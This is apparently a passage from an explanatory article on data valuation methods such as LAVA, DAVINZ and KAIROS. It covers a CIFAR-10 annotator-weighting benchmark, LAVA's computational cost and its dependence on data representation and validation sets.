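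*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested LAVA and DAVINZ on whole data sources. Five simulated annotators each labelled 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos, with error rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each method scored the annotators from small samples, and the scores determined how much each annotator's photos counted in training.

| Method | Test accuracy | Seconds to value one annotator |
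| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 74.4% | none |
| LAVA | 74.7% | 370 |
| DAVINZ | 74.8% | 11 |
| MMD | 76.0% | 1.1 |
| Nguyen and Nguyen's method | 77.9% | 0.9 |

LAVA and DAVINZ were hardly better than treating all five annotators equally, even though one annotator was always right and another was usually wrong. Part of the reason may be that Nguyen and Nguyen converted the scores into weights with a softmax function, which gives nearly equal weights when the scores are close together, even if they rank the annotators correctly.

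In a second test with 200 bird species, LAVA did not finish in a reasonable time. It solves a transport problem to find the label distance for each pair of classes, which means 40,000 problems for 200 species, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10's ten classes.

### What still has to be chosen

LAVA's values do not depend on the model that eventually uses the data, or on that model's hyperparameters and random seed, but they do depend on how the examples are represented. In a table of patient records, recording height in millimetres instead of metres would make height dominate the distances between patients. For photos, Just and colleagues extracted features with a network trained on the validation set, so LAVA still relied on a learning algorithm, though not the final one. When LAVA was used to find wrong labels, networks of different designs gave similar results, which suggests that the choice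 of network need not matter much.

KAIROS also involves learning, since it trains a classifier on the validation set to assess whether labels are plausible. It requires a similarity measure and a weight for the labels as well.

The validation set has an even larger role here, because it defines what good data look like. In one test with noisy film reviews, Zhu and colleagues found that LAVA needed 9,000 validation examples to detect bad data as accurately as KAIROS did with 30. Shen and colleagues found that Shapley values also shift with the validation set, but Shapley methods use that set only to score a model, whereas LAVA directly rewards data for resembling it. A seller who knew the validation set could supply examples that resemble it. Just and colleagues acknowledge that LAVA could miss attacks designed to look like clean data.

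This also limits LAVA's use in data markets, where Just and colleagues object to values that depend on the learning algorithm. A seller can value data before a buyer chooses a model, but still needs to know the buyer's task and have suitable validation data. Two hospitals with different patients would get different values for the same records.

LAVA gives identical values to two buyers who have the same validation data but different models, even when they need different training data. The clinic's nearest-neighbour rule classifies all four validation points correctly only when B is removed from the training data, while the ordinary rule does so only when B is included. LAVA gives B a value of −0.75 in both cases. Removing B because of this negative value would help the clinic, but it would make the ordinary rule misclassify at least one validation point.
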